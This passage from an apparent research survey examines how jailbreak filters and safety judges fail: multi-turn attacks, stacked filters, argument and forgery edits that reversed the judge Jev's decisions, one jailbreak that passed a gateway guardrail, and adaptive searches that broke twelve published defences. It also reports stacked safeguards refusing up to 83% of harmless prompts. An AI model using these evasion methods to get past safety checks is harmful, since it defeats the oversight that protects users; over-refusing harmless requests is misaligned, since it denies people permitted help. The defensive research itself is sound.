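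Chatbots that operate software on a user's behalf have a similar problem. In *Alignment Is Local* (2026), a prompt-level guardrail protected three such agents reasonably well against single requests, but the attack success rate for each was about 20 percentage points higher in four-turn conversations. For Claude, 44.2% of four-turn attacks succeeded with the guardrail, compared with 33.7% of single-request attacks without it.

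These results don't show that filters are bound to fail on conversations. According to an August 2026 survey of multi-turn attacks, also titled *SoK*, existing metrics make it hard to tell whether a defence failed because it classified badly, received too little of the conversation, or was tested unsuitably. A fair test would run the same classifier on the latest message alone and then on the full history. If the full history made no difference, better classification would be the priority.

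Luo and Han did not include multi-turn attacks, and neither did Alotaibi and Ahmed. The low attack success rates they report therefore do not apply to an ordinary chat service, where users can continue a conversation for as long as they like.

### How the protocols differ

The four main studies differ in ways that matter as much as the choice of filter.

| Study | Chatbots | Harmful requests or attacks | Grader | Harmless requests refused | Did the attacker adapt to the filter? |
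|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* | Mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behind the classifiers | 321 fixed jailbreaks, plus new attacks | People | 0.1% (transcript classifier) | Only in the new attacks |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B | 100 requests, three runs | StrongREJECT's rubric, with human checks | Vicuna: 8% with no safeguard, 26% with guard model, 83% with all seven | Yes |
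| Luo and Han | Nine, from Vicuna 7B to GPT-5.4 mini | 100 requests, then 200 for newer chatbots | HarmBench's classifier | 1.2% to 8.0% (recommended combinations) | No |
| Min and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2,215 prompts or conversations | HarmBench's classifier | 0.06% to 1.8% | No |

The false positive rates, like the success rates, are not comparable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 26% comes from harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, and includes the 8% that Vicuna refused without any filter. Min and colleagues counted only refusals by the filter, and nearly half of their harmless prompts were everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a newer version, on another set of harmless prompts.

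As with Jev, thresholds did not transfer well. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

### Whether stacking filters helps

If every filter misses some attacks, an obvious response is to use several. As with a filter and a chatbot's own safety training, the benefit depends on how far their failures overlap. Suppose two filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same set of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The share that gets past both is

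$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 20% of jailbreaks, 4% get past both when the filters' errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between errors is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1.

Filters can make the same errors without sharing any design flaw, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the attacks are difficult, and each of two filters misses 40% of those and none of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if their errors on the difficult attacks are independent, both filters miss 8% of all attacks, twice the 4% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studies checks on AI agents' actions, traces this result to earlier research on software reliability. It also cites evidence that language models from different companies agree on most of the cases that both get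 wrong, so buying filters from two suppliers does not guarantee independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate shared weaknesses from differences in difficulty between requests. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 requests succeeded. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent runs against Vicuna with no safeguards had a similar average correlation, 0.62, so much of the apparent overlap between safeguards arose because Vicuna was easier to jailbreak on some requests than others. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation by 71%.

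That comparison is by request, not by individual prompt, because each safeguard faced prompts adapted to it. The researchers also ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, drawn from all the searches. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Four of the seven safeguards let nearly every prompt through, so adding one of those four to another safeguard could block almost no additional prompts.

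They also attacked complete stacks. With all seven safeguards in place, the sentence search succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the guard model, the search succeeded 57% of the time against the stack, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard in it. The rate predicted from the separate tests was 47%, so those tests overstated how well the stack would protect.

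The increase in refusals of harmless prompts was much larger than the benefit. Vicuna with the guard model refused 26% of the harmless prompts. With all seven safeguards, it refused 83%, including 23 of 100 prompts that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Some safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so combining them can cause refusals that don't occur when each is tested separately. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, Vicuna with all seven safeguards refused 398.

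Luo and Han's results are more encouraging, probably because they combined several capable guard models and used fixed attacks. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard complemented each other well on prompts that a language model had rewritten. In an average run on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests without a filter, 16% with Llama Guard on outputs and 13% with WildGuard. If the two filters' errors were independent, the attack would succeed on about 3.5% of requests with both in place, and the measured rate was 3.75%.

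Combining the two models helped less against requests hidden among other tasks. WildGuard alone allowed 15.5% of them, and adding Llama Guard lowered this only to 13.75%. Llama Guard missed most of these attacks, so it caught few that WildGuard had missed.

Luo and Han then tested three recommended combinations on newer chatbots with 200 HarmBench requests. The largest used two input filters, a safety reminder added to the prompt, and three output filters. It cut the five attacks' success rates by an average of 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also blocked about 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, none of which the chatbots had refused without it. A combination of just two input filters blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts. However, on Gemini, the attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests succeeded on 57% of them with this smaller combination and on none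 with the largest.

The extra filters were therefore worthwhile against that attack, but not against all others. When the request was hidden among other tasks, the attack success rates for Gemini were 14% with two components, 13% with four and 16.5% with six. These small differences may be due to chance, and the larger stacks show no clear gain. An operator choosing among them would need to test each complete stack against each type of attack and count the harmless requests it refuses.

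## Adversarial tests of the judge alone

The comparisons so far sent attacks through both a filter and a chatbot. Other researchers attack the judge alone. They take an item that the judge labels correctly, edit part of the text, and check whether the label becomes wrong. An attack's reversal rate is the share of correct decisions that it turns into wrong ones. It differs from a jailbreak success rate because a prompt that gets past a filter still has to work on the chatbot.

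Such tests are older than Jev. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) attacked four safety judges, including HarmBench's classifier, and counted missed harm separately from false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites another 2025 framework, RobustJudge, in which optimised attacks could make judges label every harmful output as safe. Jev makes these attacks much easier to run because it is fast and an attacker can try many edits for a few cents.

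### Reversing Jev's correct decisions

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026, later revised) is the broadest test of Jev. Its 862 questions come from 71 scenarios, ranging from customer support to content moderation, so most have nothing to do with jailbreaks. The attacker could read Jev's probabilities but not its internal workings, and in most attacks could edit only the text that Jev was judging.

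An attacker's edit can change the correct answer. If the question is whether an email asks for a refund, and the attacker adds a request for a refund, Jev should change its answer. Hu and colleagues therefore used language models to discard edits that changed the correct answer, which left 5,586 of 7,802. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and counted a reversal only if at least two of three answers under attack were wrong.

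Overall, the attacks reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. When the researchers repeated the unedited questions, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so random variation explains almost none of the reversals. The table covers nine of the twelve types of edit.

| Type of edit | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Command to give a particular answer | 92.0% |
| Command that claims special authority | 86.1% |
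| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Another person's opinion | 57.5% |
| Changes to individual characters | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% |
| Reordered answer options | 2.4% |

Changes to the wording alone had little effect, but adding new content often reversed the decision.

Attackers reversed many more decisions when they used Jev's answers to improve their edits. On the same sample of 465 pairs of a question and an attack type, a single attempt reversed 13.1% of decisions and repeated search reversed 43.2%. If every decision were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, four attempts would reverse about 43%. The search could use many more than four, so some decisions must have been much harder to reverse than others.

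Jev itself supplied 586 of the benchmark's 862 reference answers, but three language-model agents without access to those answers agreed with nearly all of them. The review of the edits is a greater source of uncertainty than the answer key. On a small sample, its stricter stage agreed with another language model's labels only 74% of the time. If every discarded edit were counted as a failed attack, the overall reversal rate would fall to 32.3%, still far above the rate for identical repeats.

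Hu and colleagues also tested the edits found against Jev on eight open typed decision models, without searching for new ones. The edits reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions, so the weakness is not specific to Jev.

### Why arguments worked nearly as well as commands

Many defences against prompt injection teach a model to analyse outside text without following instructions in it. This can work against a command, because a command is not evidence about the question the judge has to decide. But a flawed argument makes a claim about that question, so even a judge that follows no instructions in the text has to consider the argument and recognise that it is invalid.

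Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but some of their results support it. A keyword search for commands matched only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments they counted, and the reversal rate without those 17 was 77.6%, so hidden commands don't explain the result. As a group, arguments, opinions and background information also worked better than commands on seven of the eight open models.

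Two of those seven choose the answer whose representation best matches the text and do not follow instructions. Added content still reversed more than half of their correct decisions. Some of the effect may therefore come from text that makes a wrong answer look more relevant, whether or not the argument is persuasive.

Explanations are hard for a jailbreak filter to handle because honest users give them as well as attackers. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose may say why, and that reason can properly affect the filter's decision. The filter would lose useful information if it ignored all explanations, although trusting them would make it easy to mislead.

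### A jailbreak that passed a Jev guardrail

Hu and colleagues then tested their edits on Agentgateway, an open-source program that passes messages between users and language models. Its official Jev guardrail rates each message from 0 to 3 for jailbreaking, harmful content and secrets, and rejects the message if any rating reaches 2.

The researchers sent the guardrail one well-known role-play jailbreak. It rejected the original in all three trials, with an average jailbreak rating of 2.5. After they inserted a flawed argument, the average fell to 1.8 and the guardrail passed the message in all three trials, although the message still contained the jailbreak's instructions.

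This proves that such a bypass exists but doesn't show how common it is. Hu and colleagues tried several edited versions on a copy of the guardrail and reported one that worked, so the three trials show only that this version worked repeatedly. However, the search that produced it had targeted a different question, so an attacker might not need to practise on the guardrail itself.

The case study also does not show that the jailbreak would have caused harm. The program behind the gateway returned the same fixed reply to every message, whereas a real chatbot might have refused such a familiar jailbreak. The guardrail also checks responses, and it allowed the fixed reply, but this does not show whether it would have blocked a harmful one.

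### A more favourable comparison

*Same Attack, Different Judge*, from October 2026, found Jev much harder to fool on moderation. It tested the same attack text on Jev, five general-purpose language models acting as judges, and two kinds of purpose-built safety classifier. It used fifty attack variants and four tasks, with 100 cases in most conditions.

The moderation task used TypeSafe's recommended questions on requests from JailbreakBench. Some attacks targeted Jev's interface, for example by adding forged data that looked like the result of an earlier safety check. None of the eight forgeries got a request past Jev, and two of them raised the probability Jev assigned to a jailbreak attempt. Direct commands got at most 1% of the flagged requests past Jev.

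The forgeries worked better on phishing detection, where the judge decides whether an email is fraudulent. Of the emails that Jev had flagged, one forged check got 19% past it, another got 24%, and the two together got 29%.

The table compares the judges. "Reframing" means adding a sentence that makes a harmful request look like a request for something milder. "Flagged" includes messages sent for review as well as those blocked.

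| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flagged requests passed after reframing | Flagged phishing passed after combined forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 28% |
| Three GLM models | 81–89% | 9–12% | 15–28% | 8–11% |

Jev's lead over the GPT models under reframing is large, but not all of it is clearly an advantage. The reframed message asks for less than the original, so a judge could reasonably pass it if the chatbot would give only the milder answer. The test included no chatbot, so it can't show how often a chatbot would give only that answer. Jev also flagged more harmless requests than any other judge, and the paper suggests that the same strictness explains both results.

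A purpose-built classifier was not necessarily safer. A single false statement about an email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged without it, but had no effect on Jev.

### Explaining the apparent clash

The paper attributes the difference between its tasks to moderation having a clearer rule. A judge can check a request against a list of hazards, whereas recognising phishing means weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. A forged verdict may influence the judge more when no single feature is decisive.

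This is plausible, but the decision rules also differed. In the moderation test, an attack had to leave all four hazard probabilities below 0.35 to get a request past Jev. In the phishing test, it only had to bring one probability below 0.5. Some of Jev's apparent strength on moderation may therefore come from TypeSafe's cautious thresholds, which also help explain the 27% false positive rate.

The conflict with *JevAdvBench* is simpler to explain, because the two studies used attacks of very different strength. Most attacks in *Same Attack, Different Judge* were fixed. Its searches could combine only a few prepared phrases and stopped after eight queries per item. These searches succeeded on 5 of 50 moderation requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. In *JevAdvBench*, a single attempt also reversed only 13.1% of decisions, and its high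 reversal rates came from longer searches that could write new text.

The studies also counted different things. *JevAdvBench* counted any wrong answer, including a harmless item wrongly labelled harmful, and combined results from many unrelated tasks. *Same Attack, Different Judge* counted only harmful items that passed. A reversal rate of 46.3% therefore doesn't mean that 46.3% of jailbreaks would get past Jev.

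*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found a similar contrast outside moderation. Fixed commands reversed no decisions in 10,240 tests, but an adaptive search reversed 32% of its targets. Fixed attacks can also succeed, though, and in *Hidden Risks of Jev* one that impersonated a trusted role succeeded 93.5% of the time on one service task and never on another. A fixed attack that fails is therefore weak evidence that Jev will resist attacks elsewhere.

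*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the strength of the attack from the type of task. On a content-safety set, edits found by search reversed 60% of Jev's correct decisions. The figure was 25% when the count included only edits after which two other language models still gave the correct answer. With the same restriction, the figure on a set for detecting injected instructions was 60% or 77%, depending on the question format. *Same Attack, Different Judge* classes injection detection as a task with a clear rule, so a clear rule is not enough to protect Jev against an attack that searches thoroughly for effective edits.

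These sets had only 50 or 60 items each, and the reversals include errors in both directions. The reversals still make it risky to rely on the forgeries' zero success rate. *Same Attack, Different Judge* itself warns that Jev's margin is narrow. Part of the reframing, used alone, got nothing past Jev but lowered its average severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the policy's cut-off of 2. In the gateway test, an argument found by search moved a similar rating across the same cut-off.

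The two studies are therefore compatible. Jev held up well against simple attacks on moderation, often better than much slower judges, but longer searches reversed many of its decisions on other tasks. Neither study ran a long search against TypeSafe's recommended moderation questions, the test an operator of a jailbreak filter would most want.

### Two kinds of error

Which way a filter errs matters as much as how often it errs. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. The fail-open rate is the share of prohibited items that a filter allows, and the fail-closed rate is the false positive rate.

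Azizi and colleagues tested seven open models: five small typed decision models and two versions of Qwen2.5 used as classifiers. They did not test Jev. They had six of the models screen public collections of prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic messages, with equal numbers of prohibited and permitted items. Before any attack on the filter, accuracy on jailbreaks ranged from 36% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

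| Model | Accuracy | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 68.0% | 60.7% | 3.3% |
| LAYA-ML | 36.4% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
| VON | 58.8% | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| RLCD | 70.5% | 57.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 22.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 72.7% | 0.7% |

A filter that blocks messages at random with probability $b$ has a fail-open rate of $1-b$ and a fail-closed rate of $b$. These add up to 100%, so a useful filter's total has to be well below that. The smaller Qwen model had a fail-open rate of only 22%, but it blocked almost every harmless message, which brought its total to 121%.

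These models are much weaker than Jev. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Jev was 87% to 99% accurate on six sets of injections, jailbreaks and harmful content, after the researchers had fitted its thresholds. Open models also vary widely. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), Tev1-0.8B caught only 9.6% of 125 injection attacks, while the much larger Clef-27B caught 95.2%. The low accuracy that Azizi and colleagues report therefore applies to particular small models, not to all typed decision models.

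In their attacks on the toxic messages, adding a short piece of ordinary, irrelevant text made the filter LAYA-TD allow 88.6% of those it had correctly blocked. LAYA-TD was often barely confident in its correct blocks. Across the three collections, half of them had a probability of 0.57 or less, so even a small shift could take them below 0.5.

Another attack renamed the option that allows an action without changing its written definition. On synthetic actions by AI agents, this raised the fail-open rate to between 93% and 100% for the four models that read option names. It had no effect on the two that read only the definitions. An ordinary chatbot user can't rename the options, but the attack is possible in applications that take them from an outside file or tool.

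### Why acting only on confident answers did not solve the problem

The results of *Just Ask Jev* suggested acting only on Jev's confident answers and sending the rest for review. An attacker can undermine this precaution by making wrong answers confident or by making so many answers uncertain that the reviewers can't keep up.

Hu and colleagues found both effects. They tested a rule that acts only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, using questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the cut-off, and none of those were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. The share of attacked requests that ended in a wrong automatic action was therefore

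$$0.587 \times 0.235 \approx 13.8\%$$

The other 41.3% went to a person. With a higher cut-off of 0.99, the software acted on only 37.7% of the answers, and 7.9% of those were still wrong.

The reason lies in what confidence measures. For a Choice question with $n$ options, Jev's confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{n\,p_{\max} - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that it gives to any option. The formula measures how far Jev favours one answer over the others, whether or not that answer is right. An attack that moves nearly all the probability to a wrong answer therefore produces high confidence.

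Good calibration does not prevent this either. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to each of 1,000 ordinary answers, and 950 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but an attacker who learns to produce inputs like those that led to the 50 wrong answers can get a wrong answer every time, still with a stated probability of 95%.

Azizi and colleagues found the same problem in open models. Across 1,410 decisions that their attacks reversed, the probability was on average 0.149 away from 0.5 before the attack and 0.151 away after it. Decisions close to 0.5 were the easiest to reverse, but they no longer looked uncertain once reversed. The operator sees only the attacked version, so cannot use the original closeness to 0.5 as a warning.

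Sending uncertain cases for review therefore helped little. Without review, 60.1% of prohibited items got through under attack. Reviewing the 9.6% of items on which the judge was least confident lowered this to 53.8%, while reviewing the same share at random should lower it to about 54.3% if the reviewers make no mistakes. Even with 46.4% of all items under review, 25.3% of the prohibited ones got through.

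*Same Attack, Different Judge* found a more hopeful result. Reframing got seven flagged requests past Jev, but Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so a confidence rule would have sent them to a reviewer. The attack was a fixed sentence that often barely worked, whereas the search in *JevAdvBench* favoured edits that made the answer clearly wrong. The sample is also very small, and finding no confident errors in seven cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%.

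These results don't show how well review would work for a typical Jev jailbreak filter. Such a filter would probably use a yes-or-no question, for which Jev returns a probability but no separate confidence value. The operator would have to choose a range of probabilities to treat as uncertain and test it against attacks designed to push harmful prompts below that range.

### Five defences

Azizi and colleagues also tried to protect the open models, mostly on the synthetic agent actions. They tested five defences:

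- giving the options neutral names
- averaging the results over several sets of names
- blocking an item when two sets of names led to different decisions
- showing the model only the parts of the action that the policy mentions
- instructing the model to ignore the option names

For the first four defences, the researchers compared each defended model with an undefended one whose threshold they had adjusted to block the same share of permitted actions. The defended model did better in 45 of the 72 comparisons, equally well in 21 and worse in 6. The defences often helped, but an attacker could still defeat each of them.

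Neutral names prevent an attacker from exploiting the original names, but do not protect against misleading text in the item itself. Checking for disagreement failed more often when the attacker looked for text that misled the model under both sets of names. Telling the typed decision models to ignore names hardly helped. The same instruction protected the larger Qwen model against the name that had worked best before, but a new search found other names that raised the fail-open rate back to 100%.

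Of the five defences, showing only the relevant parts was the most reliable against the original attacks and stopped them completely. When the attacker moved the misleading text into those parts, four of the five typed decision models had a fail-open rate of 100% on at least one policy. The defence also blocked 68.7% of permitted actions on one policy.

In the most encouraging result, neutral option names raised LAYA-TD's accuracy on the public jailbreak set from 68.0% to 86.0% and cut its fail-open rate under attack from 63.2% to 3.5%. This simple change is worth trying on similar models. But the researchers directed their adaptive attacks at the synthetic actions, so the 3.5% comes from an attack that did not adapt to the defence.

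For the agent actions, they also used ordinary code to extract the exact values that mattered, such as a file's destination. This stopped attackers from adding false notes to those values, but not from choosing values that looked permitted. A simple program that applied the policy to the same values made no mistakes, so the model was no longer needed. A jailbreak prompt has no such values to extract, so a jailbreak filter still has to interpret text that the attacker wrote.

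## Attackers who adapt to the whole system

An attacker who reverses a judge's decision still needs a useful answer to the original request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a request about physical assault that produced a response about assault on the internet. Earlier evaluation methods counted this as a success, although the response didn't help with the original request.

The chances at the input filter, the chatbot and the output filter multiply. Suppose 30% of an attacker's prompts pass the input filter, the chatbot gives a useful harmful answer to 40% of those, and the output filter allows 25% of these answers. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then

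$$0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.03$$

A change that helps a prompt pass one stage can also make it fail at another. Rewording a request so that the filter misses it may keep the chatbot from understanding it too, or lose the detail that made the answer useful. But an attacker who can test prompts on the complete system can discard those that fail at any stage.

### What the attacker knows

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a model's final output, those who also see its scores, and those with full access to its parameters. The same levels of access apply to a filter.

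| What the attacker has | What an attempt reveals | What this makes possible in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Only a block or allow signal | Whether the prompt passed | Trial and error |
| Visible scores | How close a blocked prompt came to passing | Gradual improvement, even while every prompt is blocked |
| A copy of the filter | Everything, without contacting the operator | Unlimited private practice and, with the parameters, calculating which changes lower the score |

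Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score 0.5 or higher, and an edit lowers a prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.80. The filter blocks both versions, so an attacker can tell that the edit helped only if they can see the scores.

Reused judges are particularly exposed, because researchers publish judges so that others can reproduce their results. Anyone can download HarmBench's classifier, so an attacker starts at the third level. Jev's parameters are secret, but any customer can send it text and read the probabilities it returns. To practise against a particular Jev filter, an attacker would still have to guess the operator's questions and thresholds, which is easier if the operator uses TypeSafe's published recipe.

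### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With a 3% chance per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 78% chance of at least one success.

Retries can produce harmful answers even when the request isn't disguised. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 plain harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A language model applying StrongREJECT's rubric found that none succeeded in the basic test, but 25 did when the researchers collected 100 answers to each. Some of the 25 may be grading errors, because retries also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful will report at least one success for 63% of requests if it grades 100 harmless answers to each.

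Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 6% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 3%, but after fifty attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on only 48% of the requests, and further attempts cannot raise this above 50%. Whenever success rates vary between requests, putting the average into the formula overstates how many requests the attacker will break.

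*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined this effect in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially. The average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, roughly as a power of $K$, because the hardest prompts make up more and more of the remaining failures. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing every time is

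$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak results follow a clean power law and suggests that an apparent speed-up after very many attempts comes from the limited size of the test sets. Either way, testing fifty attempts per request is a poor way to predict the results of thousands.

Attempts at the same request also affect one another. If a filter always gives the same text the same verdict, resending a blocked prompt gains nothing. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt, as the searches in *JevAdvBench* did, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work. The operator may also notice the failures and close the attacker's account.

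### Breaking twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security rule of assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Prompt injection here means planting instructions in outside material, such as an email, to make a chatbot act against its user's wishes.

Their automated attacks all followed the same general cycle. They proposed texts, scored the results and used the best to guide the next round. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. The researchers largely kept each defence's original benchmark, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the grader.

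The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Spotlighting, which marks the text a model should trust, rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95%. The rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%.

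Four of the defences were filter models, the type most similar to a reused judge. The automated search had access to the filters' scores and verdicts, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary instructions, so the filters could not have caught them without blocking much more harmless material.

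These four tests all used prompt injection, so the figures may not carry over to jailbreak filters. An injected instruction can look harmless and still do damage, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, which an output filter may detect. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers, and a more capable judge might do better.

Knowing about a defence can make an attacker more successful. Against MELON, which runs a model twice and compares its actions, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case. Because the human result combines the efforts of a large crowd, it does not show what a typical attacker would achieve.

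Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Two other studies tested jailbreaks on chatbots with filters. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of layered filters on especially harmful requests. An earlier attack succeeded 0% of the time, but an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) put guard models inside an attacker's training loop. Each of three guards lowered the success rate from 77.5% to between 59% and 63%, and training helped the attacker about as much whichever guard was in place.

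### Two defences that reported holding up

Some developers report much better results from their own adaptive tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe an input filter that works much like a prompted judge. A language model grades each prompt from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, $m$, and separately for harmlessness, $h$. Each grade is an average over all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. The filter blocks the prompt if

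$$\frac{m + (100 - h)}{2} > 50$$

A prompt graded 70 for maliciousness and 20 for harmlessness scores 75, so the filter blocks it.

On Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader reduced the average success rate of three attacks that revise their prompts in response to feedback from 51.33% to 2.67%. It wrongly blocked an average of 1.92% of prompts across four collections of harmless prompts, and 6.3% in the hardest collection. These results are good evidence that SelfGrader can resist attackers who use feedback, at least with these three methods.

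The developers also ran a search aimed at the filter itself, and none of the resulting prompts got through. This result is less informative because the search targeted a single grade, while the filter's score depends on the probabilities of many grades in two separate assessments. The developers suggest this mismatch as one reason the search failed. The same method also failed against Llama Guard, a weaker filter, which passed 47% of the prompts with the searched text and 56% without it, so its failure against the stronger filter is poor evidence of that filter's robustness.

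SelfGrader's margin was also narrow for some attacks. A small change in the weight given to each grade let 36.9% of hand-written jailbreaks through, up from 1.3%. That change can move a score by at most 10 points, so at least a third of these prompts must have scored within 10 points of the cut-off. When Vicuna 13B was both chatbot and filter, the hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 25.1% of the time, compared with an average of 7.45% across six attacks.

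*GuardrailAgent* uses language-model agents to compare each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods, then compare the chatbot's response with a library of harmful ones. In one test, the developers added text intended to confuse the input check. It detected between 85.9% and 93.1% of the jailbreaks, depending on the type of added text, compared with 93.1% without any.

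In a second test, they paraphrased 1,440 jailbreaks to make them less similar to those in the library.

| Stage | Original jailbreaks | Paraphrased jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the library comparison | Not reported | 16.1% |
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Produced a successful jailbreak | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing made the attack less successful, which supports the idea that evading a filter can conflict with persuading the chatbot. But the paraphrasing targeted only the library comparison. An attacker adapting to the whole system would also have selected prompts that passed the second comparison and worked on the chatbot. The first test was also limited, because its added text followed fixed patterns. The tests therefore show that GuardrailAgent resists attacks on one part at a time, but none of them attacked all its parts at once.

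### Authors' tests and independent tests

Developers increasingly accept that they should run adaptive tests. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), which proposes another defence, describes attacks designed with knowledge of the defence as the more rigorous test. It is hard to decide when to stop testing. Once an attack fails, the developer has a publishable result, and so has less reason to try another attack than an outsider who wants to break the defence.

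The developers of JBShield, which detects signs of jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal activity, reported that an attack modified to evade it succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) then designed their own attack on the same chatbot. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the chatbot's behaviour, it still succeeded 30.7% of the time. Both teams ran adaptive tests, so readers can tell little from that label alone about how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

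Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement. Their strongest attack on it, with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This result is encouraging, but it too comes from the defence's own developers and needs the same outside scrutiny that JBShield received.

Independent tests are also biased, because researchers who fail to break a defence may never publish. Nasr and colleagues did not choose their 12 defences at random, so their attacks' success rates are strong evidence about those defences but are not an estimate of how often defences in general fail. SelfGrader and GuardrailAgent may be better than most defences.

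### How a defender can respond

The easiest response is to hide the filter's scores, so that the attacker sees only whether each attempt was blocked or allowed. Defenders would also have to drop features such as GuardShield's explanations, which show a blocked attacker what the judge detected. Hiding scores slows an attacker who has to learn from the live system. It has less effect on one who can practise on a copy or a similar model, and *JevAdvBench* found that edits made for Jev often worked on other typed decision models.

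An operator can also limit attempts. If a service closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with a 3% chance per independent attempt has about a 14% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. With ten accounts, the attacker gets fifty attempts and about a 78% chance. The limit is therefore only as effective as the checks on opening new accounts, and it doesn't stop attackers from practising on systems they run themselves.

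Suspensions also make the filter's false positives more harmful. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages will block about ten of the 500 that an honest user might send in a few months. If those errors are independent, the user has about a 97% chance of reaching five blocks and losing the account. A fairer rule would depend on how often and how seriously a user is flagged, and would require a person to review the conversations before closing the account.

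A defender can learn from attacks by retraining, but Nasr and colleagues warn that training on a fixed collection of attacks generalises poorly. In their account of earlier work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful robustness only when new attacks were generated against the model as it learned, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

When GuardrailAgent's output check catches a jailbreak that its input check missed, the system adds the prompt to its library, without retraining a model. In one test, the library started empty, and the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreaks. The gains were largest for attacks built on fixed templates and much smaller for those that a language model keeps rewriting. The system can add only the misses that its output check catches. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had worked on the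 chatbot, the output check caught just 15.9% of those that the input check had missed.

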